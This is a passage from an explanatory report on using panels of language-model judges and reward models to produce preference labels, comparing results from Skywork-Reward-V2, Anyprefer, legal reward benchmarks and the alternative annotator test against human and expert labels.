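A developer can't just use the best judge, because identifying it requires reference labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the nine on RewardBench and SNLI but only third on MNLI, where it scored 68.3%. A developer who chose it for its RewardBench score and then used it on MNLI would have done worse than the panel, which scored 72.0%.

The closer two judges are in accuracy, the more labelled pairs a developer needs to tell which is better. Suppose one judge is right on 95.5% of pairs and another on 92.7%, and their mistakes overlap as much as those of Kohli's judges on RewardBench. The developer would need about 320 labelled pairs for that lead to exceed the usual margin of error. Those labels would cost about $4,500 at the earlier estimate of $14 for one professional's opinion. That is cheap for a dataset of a million pairs but not for one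 of 2,000, and the developer would have to repeat the test for each new subject.

### What better weights can recover

Several later methods try to use the correlations between judges. Majority voting and Dawid-Skene both assume independence, so *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models the links between judges directly. In one example, two judges tend to agree when the true label is 0 and disagree when it is 1. Their disagreement is then evidence for 1, which a vote count would miss. *CARE* (2026) models shared influences on the judges, such as a preference for long or formal answers. Kohli credits an earlier version with reducing aggregation error by up to 25% but expects it to face the same limit as other methods.

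Estimating the correlations between judges takes data, which may be why Kohli's correlation-based weights were unstable. *JudgeFolio* (Wang, 2026) reduces this problem by learning from earlier tasks. It treats judges like shares in a portfolio. A judge's return on an item is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus the score expected from chance. JudgeFolio chooses the weights that maximise the panel's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by how much that return varies.

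A judge that is right on 80% of pairs has an average return of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.4, and a Sharpe ratio of 0.75. Two independent judges of this quality have a combined ratio of 1.06, because their mistakes partly cancel. If the two always agree, the ratio stays at 0.75, so the second judge adds nothing.

A few labelled items give poor estimates of each judge's skill and of the correlations between judges. JudgeFolio therefore starts with estimates from 197 earlier tasks and relies on them less as labels for the new task accumulate. From each judge's record, it carries over only the part of past accuracy not explained by agreement with the majority. This should keep a judge from getting a large weight just for agreeing with the others.

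Wang tested 30 judges on 35 new tasks. With 100 labelled items, the weighted vote made 11.5% fewer errors than an equal vote. If an equal vote were wrong on 20% of items, the weighted vote would be wrong on 17.7%. Weighting helped more with ranking models by quality, where the correlation with the true order was 0.639, compared with 0.310 for equal weights.

This result is compatible with Kohli's because the two papers measure different things. Cutting errors by 11.5% on Kohli's four datasets would close 12% to 18% of the Condorcet gap, only a little more than the best stable method did. On RewardBench, the panel's 73 mistakes would fall to about 65, still well above Claude's 45. JudgeFolio also beat the best single judge, but Wang reports that comparison as a Sharpe ratio, which doesn't show which produced more correct labels.

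*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) also argues for keeping the whole panel once some labels are available. On RewardBench, the full panel needed 75 labelled items to reach a level of performance that the top five judges needed more than 300 to match. Performance was measured by log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, so the result is most useful to a developer who wants to know how far to trust each label. The gains from complicated formulas may be modest, though. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that simple weights based on each judge's reliability often captured most of the useful information, and that many of the methods performed similarly.

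### Newer judges and a different kind of model

Kohli's judges are now old models, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found similar overlaps among newer ones. Their paper, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-labelled text. The judges scored single answers against written criteria rather than choosing between pairs of answers.

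Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. Jev works very differently from the three language models, but on 84 of its most confident errors, 96% of their verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Human raters had disagreed on many of these items, which may account for some of the overlap.

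The panel's score is the middle score of the three language models, or their majority answer on yes-or-no criteria. The table compares the panel with the most accurate of the four judges on five of the nine sets.

| Text judged | Source of human labels | Best judge | Panel minus best judge, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health answers (HealthBench) | Physicians | Gemini, 79.6% | −2.2 | −4.7 to +0.2 |
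| Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | Teaching assistants | Jev, 81.0% | −2.8 | −5.4 to −0.1 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | Trained annotators | Gemini, 54.4% | −8.0 | −12.1 to −4.0 |
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | Essay raters | Gemini, 29.9% | −12.8 | −14.8 to −10.7 |
| Chat replies (USR-TC) | Dialogue raters | Gemini, 70.9% | 0.0 | −2.5 to +2.5 |

The panel did not beat the best judge on any of the nine sets, and it was clearly worse on three. Adding Jev as a fourth member never produced a reliable gain. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best judge using the same items used for the comparison, which favours that judge, but this advantage can't explain the panel's deficits of 8 and 13 points.

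The vote went wrong on the essays because the two less accurate judges, Luna and DeepSeek, outvoted Gemini. Gemini matched the human score on about 30% of ratings, Luna on 14% and DeepSeek on 15%. All three tended to score the essays too low, Luna and DeepSeek more so. Those two were close to the case of two judges that always agree. Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, matched the human scores on 47% to 51% of essay ratings, depending on how the researchers posed the question. So a judge can make different errors from these three, although Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why Decider did so well.

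### When a panel beats its best member

*SynthAVE* shows that a panel with few effective votes can still be worth using. Its panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed every individual judge, even though it had an average error correlation of 0.36 and gave about 2.6 effective votes, close to Kohli's figures.

Effective votes measure how far the judges' mistakes overlap and leave out how much better one judge is than the others. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. Both are right on 70.2% of pairs, and they disagree on 19.5%. A third judge, whose errors are unrelated to theirs, decides the pairs on which they disagree:

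panel accuracy = 70.2% + 19.5% × third judge's accuracy

If the third judge is also right on 80%, the panel reaches 86% and is more accurate than any of its members. If the third judge is right on 90%, the panel reaches only 88%, whereas it would have reached 93% with no correlation between the first two. When one judge is clearly better than the rest, a moderate overlap between the others is therefore enough to make the panel less accurate than that judge alone.

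This explains much of the difference between the studies. Voting tends to help when the judges are about equally good, or when a developer has no labels for choosing between them. On MNLI, Kohli's panel beat its average member by 4.5 points, though it only matched the best one. With about 100 labelled items, a developer can improve on weighting the judges equally. With several hundred, the developer can check whether one judge leads by enough to justify dropping the others.

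## Skywork-Reward-V2: a small human-checked set and millions of machine labels

Developers want preference labels mainly for training, so a panel's accuracy on a test set measures the usefulness of its labels only indirectly. A more direct test is to train a reward model on the labels and see how well it judges new answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, ran one of the largest public tests of this kind for the Chinese company Skywork AI. They collected 40 million preference pairs, used a small team of annotators and a panel of language models to decide which labels to trust, and trained a series of reward models on the 26 million pairs they kept.

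The pairs came from more than 40 public datasets and already had labels, so the pipeline had to find the bad labels rather than label new answers. In over 99% of the pairs, a language model had written the prompt, the answers or both.

### How the pipeline works

The researchers started with 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. Language models wrote a short description of each pair, giving the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and a guideline for judging that pair. For the warfarin question, the guideline might be to check for drug interactions before considering tone.

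Annotators then checked some of the pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult models such as GPT-4o, but had to make the final decision themselves. If they couldn't tell which answer was better, they discarded the pair.

The first stage repeated this loop eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and test it on the human-checked ones.
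2. Search the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong choice brings in eight similar pairs, and a correct choice made with 90% confidence brings in one.
3. For each new pair, find similar human-checked pairs and put them in the judges' prompt as examples, with their labels.
4. Have several models judge the new pair several times each. Take each model's most frequent verdict, then combine the verdicts across models.
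5. Add the new machine labels to the training set and any new human labels to the checked set.

The panel of judges included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Qwen models. Stronger models, some with web search, were added later. The examples in step 3 can supply knowledge that a role prompt can't. For example, if an annotator has already labelled a pair about warfarin and aspirin, the judges may be given that label when they label a pair about warfarin and ibuprofen.

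The first stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage sorted the rest without people, using the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. The system kept a pair if its original label matched the gold model's preference and that of either the first-stage model or the judges. To save money, the system sent the judges only the pairs whose original label didn't match the first-stage model's preference.

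### How much work people did

Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, worked on the labels over about nine months. Each pair took them between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

Liu and colleagues give two figures for human labelling that are hard to reconcile. They write that humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and that the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. Over nine months, that rate gives only about 78,000 to 117,000 labels. Reaching 500,000 would have taken three to five years, so that figure is best read as a loose upper limit. The more likely total is about 0.3% to 0.5% of the 26 million pairs, at a cost of roughly $8,000 to $82,000.

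These annotators were not experts in the subjects they judged. Liu and colleagues write that non-specialists found some pairs hard to judge, and that models with search tools were the only practical way to label these pairs without paying experts. The pipeline therefore relied on machine labels where expert labels would have been most useful, and no expert checked the results.

Using experts would also cost more. In a worked example, Liu and colleagues assume a human-checked label costs $0.50 and suggest buying 50,000 of them for $25,000. At the earlier estimate of $14 for one professional's opinion, 50,000 opinions would cost $700,000.

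### What the human labels added

More data did not help much by itself. In tests on an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the training set brought almost no gain. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Curation by machines alone achieved much less than curation with human help. The table shows the reward model's average benchmark score at the start and after eight rounds of the first stage.

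| Training labels | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Machine filtering only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Machine filtering, with rejected labels reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtering with human help | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human help, with rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing the rejected labels added 4.0 points when people had helped with the filtering but only 0.3 when they hadn't. So human help seems to have made the system much better at recognising which labels were wrong. The comparison may understate the benefit of human help, because both versions used the same pairs, and the researchers had selected many of those based on the reward model's mistakes on human-checked data.

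In a separate test, human annotators also improved the reward model more when they had help. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised its score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had the machine-written descriptions, and 74.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points for unrelated reasons, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may be noise. The test supports using annotators with tools, but provides little evidence about the value of unaided non-experts.

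Liu and colleagues also asked people to check a sample of the second stage's decisions. People agreed with 86% of the labels the system kept and 92% of those it reversed. The gold reward model alone reached 84% and 88%, so most of the system's accuracy came from the small human-checked set. But if the 86% applies to the whole training set, people would dispute about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels.

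### The reward model against its judges

A reward model trained largely on a panel's labels could be worse than the panel, because it copies the panel's mistakes and adds its own. Liu and colleagues tested this by combining all their judges into one panel and comparing it with their reward models on seven benchmarks. The table shows two 8-billion-parameter versions of the reward model. The standard version was trained on the 26 million curated pairs, and the experimental version was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

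| Benchmark | Source of the reference labels | Panel | Standard reward model | Experimental reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Checkable answers | 89.6 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| JudgeBench | Checkable answers | 87.8 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| PPE Preference | Votes by Chatbot Arena users | 75.7 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| RMB | GPT-4 ratings with human checks | 82.6 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | Small errors added to one answer | 89.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
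| RewardBench | Semi-automatic, with human checks | 93.9 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | Varies by task | 83.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| Average | | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

The experimental model beat the panel by 2.6 points on average, while the standard model only matched it. Matching the panel is still useful because one small model is far cheaper to run than a group of large ones.

The panel did best on the two benchmarks with checkable answers, where it beat even the experimental model by 2.4 and 4.4 points. Many of these questions involve mathematics or code, which a judge can work through step by step. On JudgeBench's coding questions, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 100% and the standard reward model 78.6%, but on knowledge questions o3-mini scored 67.5% and the reward model 76.6%. Reasoning presumably helps less when the judge doesn't know the relevant fact.

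Liu and colleagues say that the panel fell behind mostly on subjective tasks. That fits PPE Preference, where the reference labels are simply people's choices and every method had its lowest score. It fits RM-Bench less well, since many of its pairs differ by a factual error and the difficulty is ignoring style.

### Whether high scores mean agreement with experts

None of the seven benchmarks tests whether a reward model agrees with practising professionals on open questions in their field. A high score on RMB partly reflects agreement with GPT-4, and one on PPE Preference reflects agreement with website visitors. Liu and colleagues also tested the standard reward model against human labels held out of training. The model agreed with 81.2% of them, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. But this was an internal test set, and they don't report that experts labelled it.

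Training data can also suit a particular benchmark. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes had the best score on PPE Preference (69.4), whose labels come from the same website, but it averaged only 61.7 over the seven benchmarks. The model trained on HelpSteer3, which used carefully chosen human labellers, averaged 68.2, slightly below the 68.8 for the model trained on GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback. The datasets also differ in size, prompts and answers, and the benchmarks may not cover what the specialists noticed, so this comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 labels as well as specialists do.

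Skywork's high scores are less likely to come from test questions copied directly into its training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the first 80,000 pairs came from a version of the Skywork dataset that leaves out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Liu and colleagues also removed any pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt.

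### Scores on newer tests

The same reward models did less well in two tests from 2026. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to what a particular user wants. Language models wrote four answers to the same question in different styles, then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For example, one prompt was for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another was for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community safety workshop. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model did best of the 24 systems tested, but it picked the more suitable of two answers only 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and the best of four about 49% of the time (guessing would give 25%).

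*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge long research reports with citations. The standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork model chose the better report in 68.1% of 160 pairs, compared with 91.9% for GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model not trained specifically as a reward model. Skywork did better when choosing the best of three reports, with 66.7% correct compared with 60.1% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's advantage therefore depends on the number of reports being compared, although preference labelling usually involves pairs.

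The reference labels in both tests came mainly from language models. For the research reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored each report against detailed criteria, and annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them removed cases where they completely disagreed. This kind of check removes the worst errors but can leave biases that language models share, so part of GPT-4.1's lead could come from judging the way other language models do. For *RMGAP*, people inspected a random 20% of the items.

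A similar problem affects *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for systems that carry out tasks in several steps. A panel of models scored the attempts, and two people then labelled a sample of the pairs. The two people agreed well with each other, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.86, but those figures don't measure how often they agreed with the panel.

### Anyprefer: one method for four kinds of task

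*Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made new labels for each task, whereas Skywork's reward models had to judge new material with what they had already learned. The model being trained, called the target model, writes five answers to a prompt. GPT-4o scores them using outside tools, and the best and worst answers become a preference pair. GPT-4o also rates the pair's usefulness for training. If the rating is too low, the system revises the prompts for both models and tries again. The target model then learns from the accepted pairs through DPO.

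Anyprefer uses one judge, not a panel, and its tools depend on the task. For text, it uses a web search engine and an existing reward model. For photographs and medical scans, it uses specialised image models, and for robot control, it uses a model that locates objects.

| Application | Target model | Reported gain | Example or average behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama 2 7B | 18.55% | Average accuracy on three tests rose from 51.5% to 61.0% |
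| Photographs and other images | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 3.66% | Accuracy on science questions rose from 66.8% to 70.9% |
| Medical images | LLaVA-Med 1.5 | 30.05% | Accuracy on closed questions about radiology images rose from 63.6% to 72.1% |
| Robot control | OpenVLA | 16.00% | Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 27.5% to 43.5% |

The four reported gains are not comparable because the first three are relative improvements and the robot figure is in percentage points. The 18.55% relative gain for text is a rise of 9.5 percentage points.

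The judge did not choose the preferred answers in the medical experiment, which weakens what looks like the best evidence that a judge with tools can replace experts. Zhou and colleagues found that current medical models couldn't write good enough preferred answers, so they used the correct answers and reports already in the medical datasets and took only the rejected answers from the target model. Much of the average gain also came from writing chest X-ray reports, where the measures largely count words shared with a reference report. A model trained to prefer the datasets' reports will learn their wording, whether or not it gets better at finding disease.

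The text result is better evidence for machine labels. The three tests cover school mathematics and science and have fixed answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge's taste. When GPT-4o judged without tools or revised prompts, average accuracy reached 56.9%. Tools raised it to 59.9%, and revising the prompts raised it to 61.0%. More than half of the improvement came from training on the unaided judge's labels, although Llama 2 was a weak model with plenty of room to improve.

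Zhou and colleagues also had people check the judge's scores on images. The judge was right on 89.6% of 100 examples when it had tools and revised prompts, and on 67.2% of another 100 when it didn't. The researchers selected the examples by hand and used different ones in each set, which limits the comparison.

### Better labels and better training results

A reward model can agree with more reference labels and still be no better for training. *R-Align* (2026) compared judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 with the performance of models trained using those judges, and found a correlation of only 0.366. The judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely. A measure that also included the judges' reasons had a correlation of 0.947. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with training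 results, while accuracy on prompts like those used in training was a better guide. A developer choosing between two sets of labels should therefore test them on prompts from the intended field.

Liu and colleagues used the reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning. The base version averaged 29.1 on four chat tests, and a version trained only to imitate example answers averaged 33.2. Reinforcement learning with the standard Skywork reward model raised the average to 40.9, slightly above the 40.2 of Meta's own finished version. With an older Skywork reward model of 27 billion parameters, the average was only 34.4. These results show that the curated labels were useful for general chat, but they do not show whether the labels were correct in medicine or law.

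Some 2026 methods need fewer human labels or none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model to score each step of a solution without any human labels. The model was competitive with models trained on expert annotations when used to select answers or guide training, though it may be worse at locating the step where a solution goes wrong. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model trained on a tiny language model's most confident labels scored 67.7 on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, compared with 64.4 for one trained on human labels. But another reward model produced these scores, so the result may show only that the machine labels matched that model's scoring more closely than the human labels did.

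*RightDiff* (November 2026) uses a much stronger judge than Skywork had but still depends on earlier labels. It had Qwen3.5-397B judge about 109,000 existing pairs, including some from HelpSteer3 and the first Skywork dataset, and kept only those where the model agreed with the original label. This removes many labelling mistakes, but it also removes every pair where the human labeller was right and the model was wrong. For example, if Qwen wrongly judged ibuprofen safe for someone on warfarin, the filter would discard a pair that a clinician had labelled correctly.

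## Legal answers: panels of models against lawyers

Legal answers are hard for language models to label because a wrong answer can be as fluent and well organised as a right one. However, the models can check answers against statutes, court manuals and the reference answers that come with exams. Two research teams have had language models judge legal answers using these materials. One team built preference pairs that no lawyer checked. The other compared the models' judgements with those of lawyers, but on single answers rather than pairs.

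### How ordered rules produce a preference pair

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) wanted reward models to prefer answers based on the legal sources supplied, or a refusal when those sources don't contain the answer. They started with 100 expert-written questions about the Victorian Criminal Charge Book, a public manual on criminal trials in Victoria, Australia. Each question came with the passage that answers it and a reference answer.

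For every question, they put together six sets of ten passages. Three sets contain the passage with the answer. The other three leave out that passage and everything else on its topic. Four models answered each question from each set, which produced 2,400 answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then labelled four qualities, each in a separate request:

1. **Behaviour:** whether the answer attempts the question, declines it or is unusable.
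2. **Faithfulness:** whether the passages support the answer fully, partly or not at all, or contradict it.
3. **Correctness:** whether the answer reaches the same conclusion as the reference answer.
4. **Completeness:** whether it includes the essential rule, condition or exception.

The judge labels the last three qualities only if the answer attempts the question. A fixed rule then compares two answers written from the same passages. If the passages answer the question, the winner is the answer with the better label on the first quality in the list where the two differ. If the passages don't answer the question, only behaviour counts, and a refusal beats an attempt. Ties produce no pair. The rule produced 1,220 preference pairs from 3,600 comparisons.

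One question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. Under the manual, the court may excuse someone who cannot be impartial. It is better to answer that the judge may do this but doesn't have to than to reply that the passages are insufficient to answer the question.

A lawyer might object to the order of the list. Faithfulness comes before correctness, so a fully supported answer with the wrong conclusion ranks above a correct answer with one unsupported side remark. When the passage is present, even a wrong attempt ranks above a refusal. GPT-OSS-120B labelled about a fifth of the attempts in those conditions as having at least one fault. Some pairs therefore probably teach a model that a faulty legal answer is better than none.

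### Agreement among judges

Franzone and colleagues had three other models relabel all 2,400 answers, then rebuilt the pairs from the new labels. The preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and switched in 1.2%. The remaining pairs presumably became ties.

Most of this stability comes from labels that require no legal knowledge, as the reasons for the original preferences show.

| What decided the preference | Pairs |
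|---|---|
| Attempting an answer when the passage was present | 610 |
| Refusing when the passage was absent | 347 |
| Faithfulness | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

In 957 of the 1,220 pairs, the judge only had to notice whether an answer attempted the question, and 99.8% of those pairs kept their direction. By subtraction, about 164 of the other 263 pairs (62%) also did. A developer would most want a lawyer for those 263. The four judges agreed least on faithfulness, with a kappa of 0.38, compared with 0.77 for correctness (using a version of kappa for more than two labellers).

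No lawyer checked the labels or pairs. Experts contributed the questions, sources and reference answers, so the judges' task was easier, closer to marking with an answer key than to forming a legal opinion. But the 91.7% still measures agreement among models, and Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimous and wrong. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still need to validate the labels.

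### What DPO added

Franzone and colleagues used the pairs to train small models with DPO, then tested how often each model gave the preferred answer a higher probability. They also trained on 1,600 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark for answers based on supplied documents.

In the original legal pairs, refusals averaged about 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the competing answers about 100, so a model could largely tell them apart by length. The researchers therefore used Ministral-8B to lengthen the short texts. The table shows accuracy on the rewritten legal pairs that were held out of training.

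| Training pairs | Gemma 2 2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Original legal | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General and original legal | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Rewritten legal | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General and rewritten legal | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The largest gain was 25.6 percentage points, but the rewriting probably made the test easier for models trained on rewritten pairs. When the passage was present, Ministral replaced the losing refusal with a confident answer that was not based on the sources. When the passage was absent, Ministral lengthened the winning refusal. After the rewriting, refusals were mostly on the winning side, so a model could score well by always favouring them and learning to recognise Ministral's invented answers.

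Tests on US law are more informative because they didn't use rewritten answers. Ministral's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% on 500 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes. Before training, it answered "yes" almost every time. Afterwards, it correctly answered 60.7% of the questions where the answer was "yes" and 74.2% of those where it was "no", so it had learned to tell many of them apart. On 117 bar exam questions, its rise from 56.4% to 60.7% is within the margin of error. Two Qwen models trained with DPO gained at most 2.6 points on either test.

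### The alternative annotator test

Comparing a judge with lawyers requires a standard for success, because lawyers also disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose asking whether the judge represents a group of experts better than one of its own members does. The test works as follows:

1. At least three experts and the judge label the same items, usually 50 to 100.
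2. Leave out one expert. On each item, see whether the judge or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge was at least as close, and the same share for the expert. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance for the expert's higher cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
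4. Repeat this for every expert, correcting for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

Suppose three lawyers score an answer 4, 7 and 8 out of 10, and the judge scores it 6. Without the first lawyer, the others average 7.5. The judge is 1.5 points from that average and the first lawyer is 3.5 points from it, so the judge wins. The judge also beats the second lawyer (0 points away against 1) and the third (0.5 against 2.5), although no lawyer gave the answer a 6.

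The test rewards a judge for predicting the group's typical opinion. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under this test gives the experts' average score or, for categories, their majority label. This is a sensible goal when experts differ through carelessness or taste. But if only one lawyer notices that the deadline for a claim has passed, a judge that also fails to notice will score higher than that lawyer on the item.

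### LEXam's combined judge against three lawyers

In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied this test to answers to law exam questions from the University of Zurich. They used a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Each model scores an answer against a professor's reference answer, and the panel's score is the lowest of the three. Two researchers with doctoral-level legal training wrote and refined the scoring instructions, which penalise invented or incorrect statutory citations.

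In law, one judge may catch an error that the others miss, and taking the lowest score means that judge's score decides the result. It also limits the effect of a judge that scores answers from its own model family too highly. The same rule would have been a bad one for the essays in Song and colleagues' study, where strict judges gave much lower marks than people did.

Three experts scored 50 randomly chosen answers on a scale from 0 to 10. All three had Swiss master's degrees in law and had completed or were working on a doctorate. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points on average.

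| Expert left out | Judge closer to the other two | Expert closer to the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 answers | 14 answers |
| Expert 2 | 34 answers | 16 answers |
| Expert 3 | 37 answers | 13 answers |

The panel beat all three experts, even though Fan and colleagues made the test harder to pass by setting the allowance for cost to zero. This is strong evidence for using the panel to grade answers to similar exam questions when a professor's answer is available. A developer who needs one more score can expect the panel's score to be closer to the typical expert opinion than a score from another such expert.

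GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also outperformed the experts when each judged alone, so the result doesn't show that the job needs a panel. Fan and colleagues preferred a group partly to avoid depending on one company's model.

### Why 50 graded answers don't validate preference pairs

A judge can be close to the experts on every score and still choose the wrong answer in a pair. If the experts give two answers 7 and 6 and the judge gives them 6 and 7, each score is only one point off, about half the usual gap between two experts, but the preference label is wrong. This is most likely when the answers are of similar quality. Fan and colleagues did not test pairs.

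Calderon and colleagues did test six models on 120 expert-labelled comparisons of general conversations from MT-Bench. None passed on the full set, even with the allowance of 0.2. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of the pairs, while two experts matched each other on 66%, so it was not obviously a bad judge. With about two experts per pair, the test had little data to show that a model was better than an expert, and the models are now old. Still, a model that passes the test when giving scores may fail it when comparing pairs.

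Fifty answers are also too few to reveal rare mistakes reliably. If the panel badly misjudged 3% of answers, a random sample of 50 would contain no such case about one time in five. The exams span 116 courses, so most courses had no answer in the sample. The three experts were trained in one country and graded exam answers, so their scores are weak evidence of how a practising lawyer elsewhere would judge advice to a client.

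The original test requires the same experts to label every item, which takes a lot of busy lawyers' time. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, removes this requirement, so it would be easier to run on legal pairs. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the model passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%.

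About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% with the best prompt for each.

For preference labels, passing the test can be very weak evidence that a model can replace a human labeller. On most of the preference datasets that Omar and colleagues tested, human agreement was below 0.2 by Krippendorff's alpha. In their simulations, a model that labelled at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because there was almost no agreement for it to reduce. A developer should therefore check that lawyers agree with one another before testing whether a model can replace one of them.

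### General reward models on legal pairs

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing judges on pairs that lawyers had checked. It shares its name with Franzone and colleagues' dataset but is a separate benchmark of 1,331 pairs on Chinese law. Fixed rules or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers, and five master's students in law then reviewed the proposed pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if the student who compared its answers agreed with the automatic preference.

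The checking took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each pair they kept. At Mercor's average rate of $86 an hour, that would cost $36 per pair, well above the earlier estimate of $14 for one professional's opinion. Students probably cost less, but the time spent suggests the earlier estimate is too low for long legal answers.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate at 86.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 83.7%. General reward models did worse. The 8-billion-parameter, Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 70.9%, compared with 96.4% on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues conclude that training on general preferences hardly transfers to law.

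Their own results suggest it transfers somewhat. The table compares three Skywork reward models with the ordinary models they were built from, which Huang and colleagues prompted to act as judges.

| Original model | Prompted as a judge | After Skywork's reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% | 71.4% |

Each reward model beat its original model, so the gap to Claude probably comes largely from using small models. Language may also contribute, since the pairs are in Chinese and the two Llama-based models did worse than the Qwen-based one.

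Franzone and colleagues found a more specific failure in an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, although they tested it on general documents, not legal ones. It scored 46.3% on ContextualJudgeBench, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the documents didn't contain the answer, it chose the refusal in only 2% of pairs. A model trained with it would learn to answer legal questions without evidence.

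Training on legal data didn't reliably raise accuracy. Huang and colleagues built 39,000 legal pairs from GPT-5.2's scores and trained Qwen3 8B on them in two ways. Training it to write out its judgements raised accuracy from 75.7% to 79.0%, but training it to output a single score lowered accuracy to 73.0%. Giving the untrained model a reference answer raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The older Qwen2.5 7B gained 5.0 and 6.8 points from the two kinds of training, so legal pairs can help a weaker model.

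Reference answers helped strong judges too, raising Claude Opus 4.7 to 91.8% and GPT-5.2 from 80.5% to 88.7%. LEXam's judges also had reference answers, which is a reason for caution about its result. A developer labelling new legal questions usually won't have such answers and would have to pay lawyers to write them.

Claude's 86.9% may also overstate its agreement with lawyers, because the benchmark leaves out every pair on which the student rejected the automatic label. Those pairs would have been the best test of whether a model can replace a lawyer. Without them, Claude may not be more reliable than a second human, even though two people agreed on 79% of pairs, counting ties, in a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs.

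### Citations that judges cannot open

Legal answers rely on citations, and a judge that can't open a source can judge a citation only by how it looks. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied this problem with answers to scientific questions. Researchers with access to the cited papers had already chosen between the answers, and four open models then judged the same pairs without that access.

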